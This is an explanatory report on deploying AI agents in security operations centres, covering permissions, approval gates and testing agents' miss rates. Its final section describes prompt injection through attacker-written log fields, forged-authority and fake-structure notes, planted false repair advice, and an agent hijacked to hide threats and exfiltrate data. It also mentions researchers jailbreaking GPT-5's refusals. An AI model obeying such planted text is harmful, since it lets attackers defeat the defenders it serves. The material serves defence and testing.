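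According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the lowest-risk actions under the framework are often those where the AI advises a person without touching a system. Martin's example is summarising threat intelligence for analysts. This is a sensible place to start, although advice can still do harm if analysts follow it without checking.

Chismon also wants researchers to find ways of proving deterministically, without relying on a model's opinion, that "low risk" actions really are low risk. ITPro reports two of his examples. In one, AI would analyse traffic logs to show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect. In the other, it would take a program apart to show exactly which network calls the program could make.

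Both would make a firewall change much safer, since engineers could check in advance that the new rule blocks nothing the business needs. The first is hard because logs only show the connections that clients made during the recording period, so a backup link that the company uses once a year may be missing. Analysing the program could reveal such a link, but many programs load extra code or settings while running. The analysis can include some calls the program never makes, because allowing them makes the firewall looser than necessary but keeps the program working. If the analysis misses a real call, however, the firewall could block it and break the program.

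The CrowdStrike outage shows what can happen when a company wrongly treats a change as routine. CrowdStrike's Falcon software uses deep access to Windows to monitor computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024, the company sent customers a new data file describing suspicious behaviour. Falcon tried to read a value that the file did not supply, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the crash affected 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

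According to CrowdStrike, neither an attacker nor an AI agent caused the outage. Customers could delay new versions of the Falcon program, but CrowdStrike sent data files like this one to all of them at once. Its automatic checker should have rejected the file, but the checker had a bug. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which did little for computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to restart many of them by hand to delete the file. A SOC that asks whether an action is reversible should therefore also ask whether its effects are. For example, a SOC can remove a bad firewall rule in seconds, but the business cannot recover the orders that customers placed elsewhere in the meantime.

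An agent with the same access as Falcon could do similar damage by repeating one wrong decision on every machine. Acting on a few machines first and waiting to see whether they keep running would have been the most helpful precaution in 2024, and it works for agents too.

### Whether attackers leave time for approval

In the joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They suggest checking whether a repetitive process is worth keeping before giving it to an agent. An organisation that deploys an agent should give it little access and autonomy at first and expand both only as evaluations justify it.

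This guidance is more workable if it is read as letting an agent act alone on low-risk tasks and only propose anything riskier. A literal reading would keep agents out of most SOC work, because logs and reported emails are full of sensitive information. It would also make the guidance's controls for high-impact actions, including human approval, unnecessary. Under the more workable reading, the SOC still has to decide whether the agent may read sensitive logs, and it should limit which ones the agent can open.

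Critics of this caution say that attackers will not wait for approval. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, an opinion article, argues that AI can chain together finding a flaw, exploiting it and moving through a network, leaving defenders no time to "validate, escalate and decide", though it gives no timings. The NCSC has similar concerns. It says attackers with AI can already cut reconnaissance and the search for flaws from weeks to minutes, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. It also expects attackers to run entire intrusions autonomously before long, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense*.

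The NCSC's response is Cyber Shield, a national defence system it is planning with the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. FutureScot describes "red" agents that would search for weaknesses and "blue" agents that would detect and contain breaches in real time. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, the first stage is to find flaws and threats, then automate repairs. Each organisation would control its own agents and could authorise them to make significant changes to live systems. At national level, the system would automatically block known malicious domains.

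The NCSC's plan for agents that change live systems is compatible with Chismon's warning. He acknowledges that nobody has yet made such actions safe enough, and the NCSC is preparing a research agenda on the problem as part of Cyber Shield. It also plans to test the system with selected government bodies and critical industries before any wider release. A SOC therefore can't take Cyber Shield as evidence that agents can already do what the NCSC hopes they will.

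MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that fast automated attacks are much older than AI agents. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 spread between networks without human help and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. It encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand, because someone activated a kill switch in its code. The example also supports the critics' main point, because no manager could have approved each disconnection in time. A patch that Microsoft had released two months earlier would have protected those computers.

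Some defences against more recent attacks also work without an agent or an approver. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that criminals have adopted ARTEX and similar tools, which use groups of agents to probe for weaknesses. Infrawatch, a security intelligence firm, found 10,848 services running such tools, although this figure does not measure successful attacks. The NCSC says these tools mostly exploit easy targets, such as default or leaked passwords. Its advice of 24 November includes limits on how many requests an account can make, and decoy credentials that trigger an alarm when used. A request limit works in milliseconds, and engineers can test it beforehand. The NCSC expects agents to become the best defence in time but wants organisations to get these basics right first.

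Advocates of speed are right that approval can come too late. If ransomware starts spreading from a laptop at 3 a.m. and the analyst who must approve isolating it starts work at 9, the laptop will already have infected others. But this argument applies to a few containment actions, and hardly applies to closing alerts or deleting emails. In Mandiant's data, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, and removing an hour's wait for approval would have done little to shorten that.

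Agents that act faster also spread mistakes faster. Rik Ferguson of Forescout, which sells security products, favours Cyber Shield, but he says in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that a wrong defensive action in a critical environment "can be as disruptive as the attack itself". His warning is more credible than his support because of his company's commercial interest in security.

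The two sides are compatible if a person approves a type of action in advance, with limits, and the agent carries it out without asking each time. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs proposes this in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*. He would pre-approve low-risk, reversible actions on systems with a clear owner, once the team has tested how to undo them, and still require approval for each change with broad or uncertain effects. The laptop rule with its hourly cap is one example of pre-approval. Analysts also get fewer requests this way, which matters because people who approve requests all day tend to do so by habit.

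### Turning the decision into permissions

Telling an agent not to change the firewall does little good if it has a password that lets it do so. A manipulated or overreaching agent may ignore the instruction, so the limit has to be built into what its accounts and tools can do. The NCSC's interim advice of 20 August 2026, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, also warns against relying only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework.

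The joint guidance illustrates the danger with an invented company that uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to trust whatever it produces. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. This activity triggers no alerts and looks like a trusted agent's normal work in the logs.

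Like Hardy's compiler, the agent is a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into misusing its permissions. A security operations center (SOC) would face the same problem if an agent that controlled its firewall used an outside service to look up suspicious addresses. An attacker who took over that service could return text that gets the agent to open a port. Five controls would make this attack harder.

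The SOC should give each agent its own account and cryptographic keys. If several agents share an account, investigators cannot tell which of them changed a rule, and revoking the account stops them all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and keys and denying access to any not listed. Each outside tool should also run under its own account, so that anyone who takes over the tool does not gain the agent's access.

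Tools should be read-only by default. The guidance suggests separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In a security operations centre, the Reader would search logs and send the Actuator a short request naming an action and a target. The Actuator would carry out the request without seeing the logs. An attacker's note in the logs could still mislead the Reader into requesting the wrong action, but the request would succeed only if the Actuator accepts that action. The log system itself should enforce read-only access, because a tool labelled "search" may run under an account that can also delete.

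Credentials for anything beyond reading should be short-lived and issued when the agent needs them. The guidance calls these just-in-time credentials. A thief could do little with a credential that lasts five minutes and can only isolate one named laptop, but could use a permanent password for the EDR console to isolate every machine in the company.

A system outside the agent should check that each action is authorised. In another of the guidance's invented cases, a customer support agent gets its permissions at start-up and keeps relying on them. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component can use the agent to reach account-management functions, because nothing checks whether each request is still allowed. The same could happen in a SOC if an analyst grants an agent extra access for one incident and nobody withdraws it afterwards.

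The approval gate also has to be outside the model. The agent sends a request to a separate service, which holds the credentials and the SOC's rules. Suppose the agent decides at 3 a.m. that a laptop is infected and asks to isolate it. The service confirms the agent's identity, finds the laptop in the inventory of laptops, checks that the agent has isolated only one other in the past hour, and issues a credential for this one. If the agent then asks to disable an administrator's account, the service withholds the credential and calls the on-call analyst.

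The service should show the analyst the exact command and target, along with the underlying evidence, because the agent's summary may repeat an attacker's claim. The approval should cover only that command and expire soon afterwards, so that the agent cannot get approval to disable one account and then disable another. The guidance says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. It would also bar agents from changing their own privileges and require a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

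None of these controls checks whether a permitted action is justified. If an attacker's note persuades the agent to close a real alert, every check still passes because the identity is genuine, the credential is valid and the action is on the list. The controls limit the damage such a mistake can do, but the SOC still has to find out how often the agent makes it.

Permissions also go out of date, as Hardy's company found when it gave the compiler access to a new directory. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* recommends a table with one row for each type of work in which an agent's mistakes would be serious or hard to reverse. Each row has an expiry date and records how independently the agent may perform each action, who is responsible for it, where a person can step in, what harm remains possible and what would trigger a review of the decision. The decision should be reviewed before the expiry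 date if there is a new model version, a new outside tool or a new kind of target, such as servers on a list that used to contain only laptops.

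## Testing how many attacks the agent misses

Before a SOC lets an agent close alerts, it can measure how many real attacks the agent would dismiss by mistake. The most direct way is to have the agent use its usual tools to investigate past alerts that the team already knows were real attacks or false alarms, then compare its verdicts with the known answers. The test should report the miss rate separately from the share of false alarms that the agent passes on to analysts.

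### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, and 10 of them come from real attacks, one alert per attack. Two agents each close 90% of the false alarms, which leaves 99 false alarms for analysts to read. One agent misses 40% of the attacks and the other misses 3%. The last column shows an agent that closes every alert without reading it.

| | Misses 40% | Misses 3% | Closes everything |
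|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts to read per day | 105 | about 109 | 0 |
| Attacks lost | 4 a day | about 2 a week | 10 a day |
| Overall accuracy | 89.7% | 90.1% | 99.0% |

With the better agent, analysts read about four more alerts a day and miss 26 fewer attacks a week. Its accuracy is less than half a point higher, and still lower than the useless agent's, because 99% of the alerts are harmless and largely determine the score.

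The share of closed alerts that are harmless is just as misleading. It is 99.6% for the agent that misses 40% of attacks. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, it was lower, at 99.3%, for an agent that missed only 3.1% of attacks, because attacks made up 18% of the alerts.

Tests of real models also show that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily catch more attacks. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 35 alerts, five of them real attacks. GPT-5 classified 97.1% of the alerts correctly and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 51.4%, but all four models caught four of the five attacks. The difference in accuracy between GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini came entirely from false alarms. On another set, with 50 attacks and 50 false alarms, GPT-5 was more accurate than Claude 4.5 Sonnet (98% versus 96%), but it missed two attacks and Claude missed none.

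A low miss rate should be read alongside the share of false alarms the agent escalates. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks, or 2.9%, but escalated 85 of 319 false alarms. At that rate, analysts in the invented SOC would receive 264 false alarms a day instead of 99. The paper compares the agent's detection rate of 97.1% with 85–90% for experienced analysts, but the human figure is a general estimate. A SOC that wants this comparison should give its own analysts the same alerts as the agent.

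### Setting up a fair test

The first task is to collect enough real attacks. The prototype in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* classified all six of its alerts correctly, but only four of them were attacks. An agent that misses half of all attacks would still catch all four one time in 16. If an agent catches 10 attacks out of 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it catches 100 out of 100, that upper limit falls to about 3%.

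Few SOCs have 100 recent attacks on file. At 1,000 alerts a day and one real attack per 10,000 alerts, collecting them would take almost three years. A penetration-testing team can supply more by staging attacks and recording what it did and when. Its records also include attacks that the SOC's analysts failed to notice, which the SOC's own incident records necessarily omit. The staged attacks should vary in method, because 100 copies of the same scan give little more information than one.

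Alerts are usually labelled harmless because an analyst judged them so at the time, and some of those judgments will be wrong. When the agent escalates an alert that an analyst once closed, a second analyst should investigate before anyone counts the escalation as an error.

The team then loads the old logs into a copy of the SIEM and gives the agent one alert at a time. The agent has to find the rest of the evidence itself, since choosing what to search for is a large part of the job. Jajodia and colleagues skipped this step and gave the models a file of network traffic containing the relevant evidence. This may partly explain why their results differ from those of Tsegai and colleagues, whose agents had to search a SIEM and missed far more.

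The copy must not contain the answer. If the agent can read a ticket that says "confirmed malware, laptop wiped", the test only measures whether it can find the ticket. The team should hide closing notes, lessons saved in the agent's memory after the incident, and blocklists that analysts updated because of it. It should also hide any log entry that arrived after the agent would have made its decision, because an attack is often obvious a day later.

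Adjusting the agent's instructions after seeing its errors is useful, but the new version then needs a test on alerts that weren't used to adjust it. The test needs several runs on each alert, since the agent's answers can vary. The *SIR-Bench* figures are averages over 10 runs, which differed by one to three percentage points.

Finally, the team should count attacks as well as alerts. If an attack raises five alerts and the agent wrongly closes four, an analyst may still catch the attack by reading the fifth. The team should count attacks that raised no alert separately, because a triage agent had no chance to catch them.

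### Fewer false alarms at the cost of lost attacks

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) shows how much these choices matter. He simulated a company of 200 people, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure, and injected 26 types of attack. Conventional detection software combined suspicious events into alerts. A language model then read each alert, along with up to 25 of the underlying events and background such as who owned the machine, and decided whether an analyst should see the alert.

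In one two-day simulation, Canale tested two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4 on a low reasoning setting. Both removed about 90% of the false alarms, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about three. But of the 59 alerts in which the model could see part of an attack, Gemini 4 closed 21 and flash-lite closed 31.

Some of these attacks had raised other alerts that stayed open. Of the 39 attacks that the detection software had caught, 12 disappeared entirely from the analysts' queue with Gemini 4 and 17 with flash-lite. The simulation contained 73 attacks, so 34 had never raised an alert. With Gemini 4, analysts would have seen alerts for 27 of the 73.

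Canale also let Gemini 4 search for its own evidence, which reduced the number of attacks it missed from 12 to nine of the 39 but raised the number of false alarms it passed on from 3.3 to 9.3 a day. Without background tables linking people to their devices and accounts, the share of all attacks that remained after flash-lite's triage fell from 30% to 21%, with no change in false alarms. A test that gives the agent better records than it will have at work will therefore understate its miss rate.

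A simple rule reduced the number of missed attacks from 17 to 11. Flash-lite could close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 90% and the detection software's risk score was below 0.9. But false alarms rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day.

Canale then built a better system around the model. It combined related alerts more carefully and sent the riskiest ones directly to analysts, bypassing the model. Over three simulated periods, the detection software caught 127 attacks, of which 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but it missed none of the other 25 attacks because at least one alert from each stayed open. A SOC that counted only alerts would therefore have rated the system much lower than it deserved.

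Canale did not get the same perfect result when he ran the finished system on three new simulated periods. Gemini 4 missed four attacks, including two of types that nobody had used to tune the system. He found a similar weakness in a small open model he had trained for triage. It wrongly closed 11% of alerts for familiar types of attack and 36% for new types. A fair test therefore needs some attacks unlike any that the team used to write rules, instructions or training examples.

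Canale was testing an architecture he had proposed, so his unfavourable findings are more persuasive than his favourable ones. The rates may not carry over to a working SOC, because his simulated company logs everything and suffers about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of that size would.

### How AIDA closed fewer real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an agent, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Although the agents had the search tools of a real SIEM, the best missed 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. The best agent was also the simplest, making up to three searches before giving its verdict.

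Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. One design, ReAct, chose each search based on the last result. It closed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned a record. Because most alerts are harmless, closing an alert after an empty search is usually correct, so the problem is clear only when testers count missed attacks separately.

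Asking an agent to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. One design reviewed its verdict in the same conversation as its investigation, which corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong. Another wrote itself a list of checking questions, which corrected 25 verdicts but made 132 wrong. The agents also took no more care before closing an alert than before passing it on. Four of the five designs had found fewer records when they closed an alert than when they passed one on.

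The researchers used these findings to design AIDA, which divides the work among four parts. A Strategist decides what to search for and proposes a verdict. An Executor, which is ordinary software without a language model, runs the searches and records whether each one succeeded, found nothing or failed. An Adversary receives the proposed verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and checks for contradictions and gaps. A Judge then decides, or sends the Strategist back for more evidence. To close an alert, the Judge needs evidence of a harmless explanation or a search thorough enough to justify closing it.

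On the same alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed seven attacks, or 3.1%. It passed on only 12 of the 1,022 false alarms. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before passing one on, so the stricter rule for closing did change how it worked. It had at least one record before deciding on each attack alert. An investigation took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

It would be natural to credit the separate reviewer for the lower miss rate, but a follow-up test on 300 alerts, including 54 attacks, points elsewhere. The researchers removed one part at a time. These counts follow from the rates they report:

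| Parts in use | Attacks missed, of 54 | False alarms passed on, of 246 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 4 | 1 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attacks than the full system. The review mainly removed false alarms. In the full test, all 31 verdicts that the Judge overturned were false alarms that the Strategist would have passed on. The lower miss rate therefore seems to come from how the Strategist gathers evidence and from its instructions. It is instructed to try other search terms and time windows when it finds nothing, to treat closing an alert as the riskier choice, and to pass on an alert whose own text shows signs of an attack tool, even if no other evidence turns up. The test didn't measure the effect of each instruction separately.

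AIDA's 3.1% miss rate comes from a test in which most attacks were easy to separate from harmless alerts. Two detection rules, both for error responses from a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the false alarms. A filter that passed on every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed five attacks, two fewer than AIDA, and passed on no false alarms. Nobody should deploy that filter, because a real web server also produces such errors for harmless reasons, but a test should include a simple rule like it for comparison.

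Nearly all of these alerts came from an attacker scanning a website for hidden pages and weaknesses. The other five were less routine, and AIDA missed four of them, including one of the two in which the attacker gained higher privileges on a machine. That miss could matter more than dozens of missed scans. A SOC should therefore report the miss rate separately for each type of attack and decide in advance which types the agent must never miss.

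Tsegai and colleagues also tried AIDA on a second recorded scenario, which included password cracking and data theft. AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts. That is encouraging, but with so few alerts, the true miss rate could be as high as 25%.

### Errors in full investigations

An agent can make more kinds of mistakes when it investigates an incident than when it judges a single alert. In the main part of their study, Jajodia and colleagues gave 11 models 25 incidents adapted from public training exercises for analysts, with 229 questions in total. A typical question was whether anyone had scanned the network and, if so, from which address. The models could run forensic tools and install others.

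Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, correctly answering an average of 82% of the questions in each incident. But it answered every question correctly in only eight of the 25 incidents, and GPT-5 did so in five. Each incident had about nine questions, and early errors often caused later ones. For example, a model that failed to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic could not answer any question about what the PDF did.

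Other errors came from mistyped commands and shallow searches. When asked for the source of a scan, weaker models picked the address that had sent the most traffic, while stronger ones looked for an address that had tried many ports. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, often repeated the same command until it ran out of turns.

Newer models fail less often, but their failures can be harder to spot. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions and got another 19% wrong. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave up on fewer than 2%, ran out of turns on 5%, and got 11% wrong. An analyst can see when an agent has given up and take over, but a wrong answer may look like a correct one.

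The models also did much better on some parts of an attack than others. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered every question about reconnaissance, such as scanning, but only 74% of those about how attackers hid their activity. The attacks in the AIDA test were mostly reconnaissance, which models handle best.

The questions gave the models some help, because asking a model about scanning directs it to look for scanning. A SOC can avoid this by asking the agent for a complete account of a past incident and checking it against the facts that analysts established, including how the attacker got in and which machines and accounts they used. The SOC should treat a missed machine as a failed investigation even if the rest is right, since the attacker may still control that machine after containment.

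GPT-5 stopped on some tasks because its safeguards treated them as policy violations, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, to finish the evaluation. A SOC shouldn't do this with an agent it plans to deploy. It should record each refusal and check that the alert goes to a person.

### What public data leaves out

The three studies can help find weaknesses, but a particular SOC can't work out its own miss rate from them. Most public collections of network attacks come from laboratories, according to the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025). Organisations that publish real traffic have to anonymise it, which often removes the content an investigator would want to read. The survey also cites an estimate that public collections cover only 33% of known attacks, and notes that some of their simulated attacks would not have worked on a real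 network.

Results can also change from one dataset to another. *Expectations Versus Reality* (2024), which compares older intrusion detection systems on five datasets, warns that a system tested on its developers' own data may do worse elsewhere. Canale saw this when he moved from his simulation to 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. His detection software found the staged intruders only once, even when he allowed it 100 false alarms a day. Millions of harmless first-time logins looked much like the intruders' logins, and he had no records from other systems to tell them apart.

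A model can also score higher on public data if it read the solutions during training. Jajodia and colleagues reworded the incidents and renamed the files to reduce this risk. They also tested the models on some exercises published after their training data ended, and the models ranked in the same order.

A public test also cannot include what is normal in one organisation. An agent might close an alert about a midnight database copy because the company makes a backup at that hour, or escalate every remote login by a supplier because it doesn't know about the supplier's contract. It may also depend on a log that the company doesn't keep. In *SIR-Bench*, the agent did worst on attacks that ran malicious files, which the paper attributes to limited telemetry from the affected machines.

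A SOC can fill these gaps with a trial on live alerts, in which the agent records its verdicts but cannot close anything. Analysts work through the queue as usual without seeing those verdicts, and the team compares the two sets afterwards. A few weeks of this will reveal false alarms specific to the organisation. The trial will probably include too few real attacks to estimate a miss rate, so the team should stage some. It also needs a separate test with text that attackers have written to mislead the agent, because ordinary past alerts contain little of it.

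### When to repeat the test

A measured miss rate applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and logs that was tested. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five other models on the 300-alert set, the share of attacks caught ranged from 9% with Llama 3.1 8B to 100% with Gemma4 31B. Gemma4 also raised 31 false alarms, compared with one for GPT-4.1. Model size did not reliably predict the share caught, since a model with 9 billion parameters caught 93% of the attacks and one with 120 billion caught 61%. A SOC should therefore test again whenever it changes the model, even if the vendor calls the new one an upgrade.

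Changes to the instructions need a new test as well. An instruction to pass on fewer alerts, for example, will probably raise the miss rate. A new search tool or log source can help the agent find more evidence, but a badly connected one can return empty results. The same happens when a log source stops delivering data, so the SOC should monitor each source. New detection rules produce types of alerts that the agent has never seen, and the SOC should test the agent on each type before letting it close those alerts.

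Each new task needs its own test, because models that are overcautious on one task may not be cautious enough on another. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, asked four older models to decide how urgently an organisation should deal with 384 known software flaws. All four overrated the urgency more often than they underrated it. A SOC that knew only this result might expect its triage agent to be overcautious too.

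Repeating a test is cheap once the team has built it. At AIDA's cost per alert, running it on 1,000 alerts would cost about $110, less than many SOCs would pay for a few hours of an analyst's time. The team should compare the old and new versions alert by alert, because two versions can get the same score and make different errors. In AIDA, GPT-4.1 and the 9-billion-parameter model had identical scores but gave different verdicts on two alerts. If the new version misses an attack that the old one caught, the team should find out why before deploying it. Until then, the SOC can keep the old version or let the new one recommend closures for an analyst to approve.

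## Protecting the agent from logs and files written by attackers

A low miss rate on past alerts doesn't show how well an agent will handle text that an attacker has written to mislead it. An agent that catches 97% of ordinary attacks could still dismiss most attacks that include well-written text of this kind, so a SOC needs separate defences against it and has to test whether they work.

### From a web request to a wrong verdict

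In the web server example, the attacker's note sits in the browser line of the request that carries the SQL injection. It affects the verdict in three steps:

1. Logging software copies the record to the SIEM and splits it into named fields. The note now sits beside facts that the server recorded itself, such as the time and the sender's address.
2. When the request raises an alert, the agent searches for related records. Its software turns the results into text and adds them to the model's context, which also holds the SOC's instructions.
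3. The model produces a verdict from all of that text. If the note looks like a colleague's comment that the request is approved, a harmless verdict becomes more likely, and the agent may close the alert.

The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or knowledge of the SOC's instructions. Knowing which fields the agent will read helps, but an attacker can try them all. For *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues built a tool that does this automatically. It finds a site's public pages and forms, then sends malformed requests with the attacker's text in every field it can change. Malformed requests work well because programs tend to log an error together with the input that caused it. On a test social network, 120 requests left the text in 29 records.

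### Types of hostile text

Pandey and Bhujang divide such notes into four types. A direct override is an order to the model to ignore its instructions. Forged authority is a comment written to look as if it comes from an administrator or team leader. Imitated structure copies the markers that separate logs from the rest of the model's context, so that a fake end-of-log marker and a ready-made verdict seem to come from the SOC's own software. The fourth type is an order disguised as encoded data.

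Other attacks are less obvious. An attacker can falsely explain an error in a note and recommend a harmful repair. They can also split a message across several requests so that no single record looks suspicious. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's tools can make it return false data with no instruction in it.

*Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference, lists four effects on SOC agents: the agent may dismiss a real attack, investigate a decoy, fail to reach any conclusion, or use its tools as the attacker directs. A defence against one may do little about the others.

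### How notes changed labels and summaries

Pandey and Bhujang measured how their four types of note affected GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each test they generated 200 log records, 120 of which described attacks such as SQL injection and logins with stolen passwords. They added a note to one random field of each attack record. The model then labelled each record, summarised it or recommended a response. Four types of note, three tasks and four levels of defence made 48 combinations.

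Notes that forged authority led the undefended model to label 68% of the attacks harmless. Direct overrides hid none, probably because developers train models to resist that familiar wording. Orders disguised as encoded data failed in every task. The model recognised every attack that carried one of these ineffective notes, so its misses elsewhere must have come from the notes rather than from poor judgment of the attacks.

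Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. With no defence, imitated structure caused 96% of them to leave out the attack, play it down or end in a false verdict. In one case, the model described a request containing an obvious SQL injection as routine application traffic. Few of the corrupted summaries used the label "benign", so software that checks only for that word would have missed nearly all of them.

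The three defences all put each field between labelled tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. One did nothing more. Another also replaced suspicious wording before the model read it. The last instead forced the model's answer into one of a few permitted labels or sentences. The table gives the share of attack records on which each of the two effective notes succeeded:

| Note and task | No defence | Marked fields | Marked and filtered | Marked, with fixed output |
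|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged authority, label | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Forged authority, summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Forged authority, response | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Imitated structure, label | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Imitated structure, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Imitated structure, response | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Pandey and Bhujang report that fixed output, the strongest of the three defences, cut the average attack success rate from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8%. But that average includes two types of note that almost never worked, and an attacker has no reason to keep using them. For forged authority and imitated structure alone, the average fell from about 50% to about 24%.

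These figures come from one small, old model. The records were generated from templates, whereas real logs contain cut-off fields and other oddities that might make a note more or less effective. The model also judged each record separately. An agent that also checks the database server's traffic is more likely to notice the theft, but it may read more hostile text in the process.

A larger study suggests that the weakness isn't limited to GPT-4o-mini. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them hostile. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. This rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's because it also covers attempts to create false alarms, extract information and take over the output. Filtering, stricter instructions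 and output checks together still let 8.4% of attacks through.

An 8.4% success rate gives an attacker a poor chance of getting the agent to close one particular alert. But if closing any one of 27 alerts would be enough, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is about 90%. The failed attempts would still leave alerts behind, so this works only if analysts don't connect them.

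### Agents that repair systems or investigate computers

A wrong label delays the response to an attack, but an agent that can change systems may carry out part of the attack itself. Pasquini and colleagues studied IT operations agents, which diagnose and repair faults. The notes used in their attacks give a plausible cause for a fault and then a repair that would weaken the system, without telling the agent to disregard anything.

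Suppose an attacker requests hundreds of pages that don't exist, and each request contains text that blames the errors on an incompatible database version and recommends an older one. The burst of errors raises an alert, which starts the agent. The agent searches the logs for a cause and finds the attacker's explanation. If it installs the older version, the attacker can exploit a known flaw in that version.

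Pasquini and colleagues tried this on three test applications with two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. The agent's solution matched the attacker's in 90% of 180 runs. A different model judged the matches, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgments they checked by hand. The attack succeeded less often against GPT-4.1 (84%) than against GPT-4o (96%), but neither is a current model.

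The attack worked least often, at 82%, on a hotel booking application where outsiders could put text only into recorded page addresses. Web software replaces spaces and punctuation in an address with codes, which garbled the note. A SOC can't count on this accidental protection, but it shows why a test should use the organisation's real logging software.

The agents sometimes made the false repair more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and added it to the attacker's explanation. A manager asked to approve the repair could easily take this correct, non-public detail as proof of a careful investigation.

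Standard prompt injections were much less effective than the notes used in the earlier tests. The researchers replaced those notes with ten well-known types of injection in the setup that had been easiest to attack. None succeeded, and the agent recognised the text as hostile in just over half of the runs. A vendor could truthfully advertise that result even though the same agent accepts nearly every false explanation, so buyers should ask which types of text a vendor used in its tests.

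*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) shows how much the choice of model can matter. The study gave eight models cloud logs containing 32 hostile texts, with five trials of each. When allowed to make repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none of the planted commands word for word, while Llama 3.3 70B ran 86.2% of them. When told not to execute fixes, most models ran 0%, but Llama still ran 30%. Claude's result is encouraging, but it covers only exact copies of commands, and a model that refuses to run a planted command might still believe a planted explanation.

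Investigation agents face a different risk because they examine computers that an attacker already controls. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk for Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima attacked an agent that used Velociraptor, a tool for collecting evidence from computers and running commands on them. The attacker controlled a Windows machine and hid text in the settings of a scheduled task, where investigators routinely look for malware that restarts itself. The text imitated the end of one data record and the start of another, then claimed to come from a security administrator.

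Nakajima got the agent to report that it had found no threat. Different wording made it report a legitimate Microsoft Edge update task as malicious and invent reasons. He also got it to run an attacker's program through Velociraptor with high privileges, to spread to a Linux machine and to send data outside the company. For these attacks, the planted text only asked the agent to open a file as part of its investigation, and the file contained the next instruction. He demonstrated all the attacks but measured a success rate only for hiding the threat.

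### False results from the agent's own tools

An agent may rely on other security software to identify suspicious connections. If that software is wrong, its report can mislead the agent without containing a hostile instruction that a filter could find. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) tested how such errors affect a language model. Four detectors examined network connections, some harmless and some from five types of attack. The model read their reports, then either gave its own verdict or passed the connection to an analyst. Zhang replaced the reports of one, two or three detectors with the same wrong answer.

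When no detector was corrupted, the two main models were right at least 97% of the time. One corrupted detector cut their accuracy to between 50% and 72%. When they weren't right, they usually passed the connection to an analyst, and they adopted the detector's wrong answer in at most 2% of all cases. With three detectors corrupted, they were right at most 8% of the time and adopted the wrong answer in about half of the cases.

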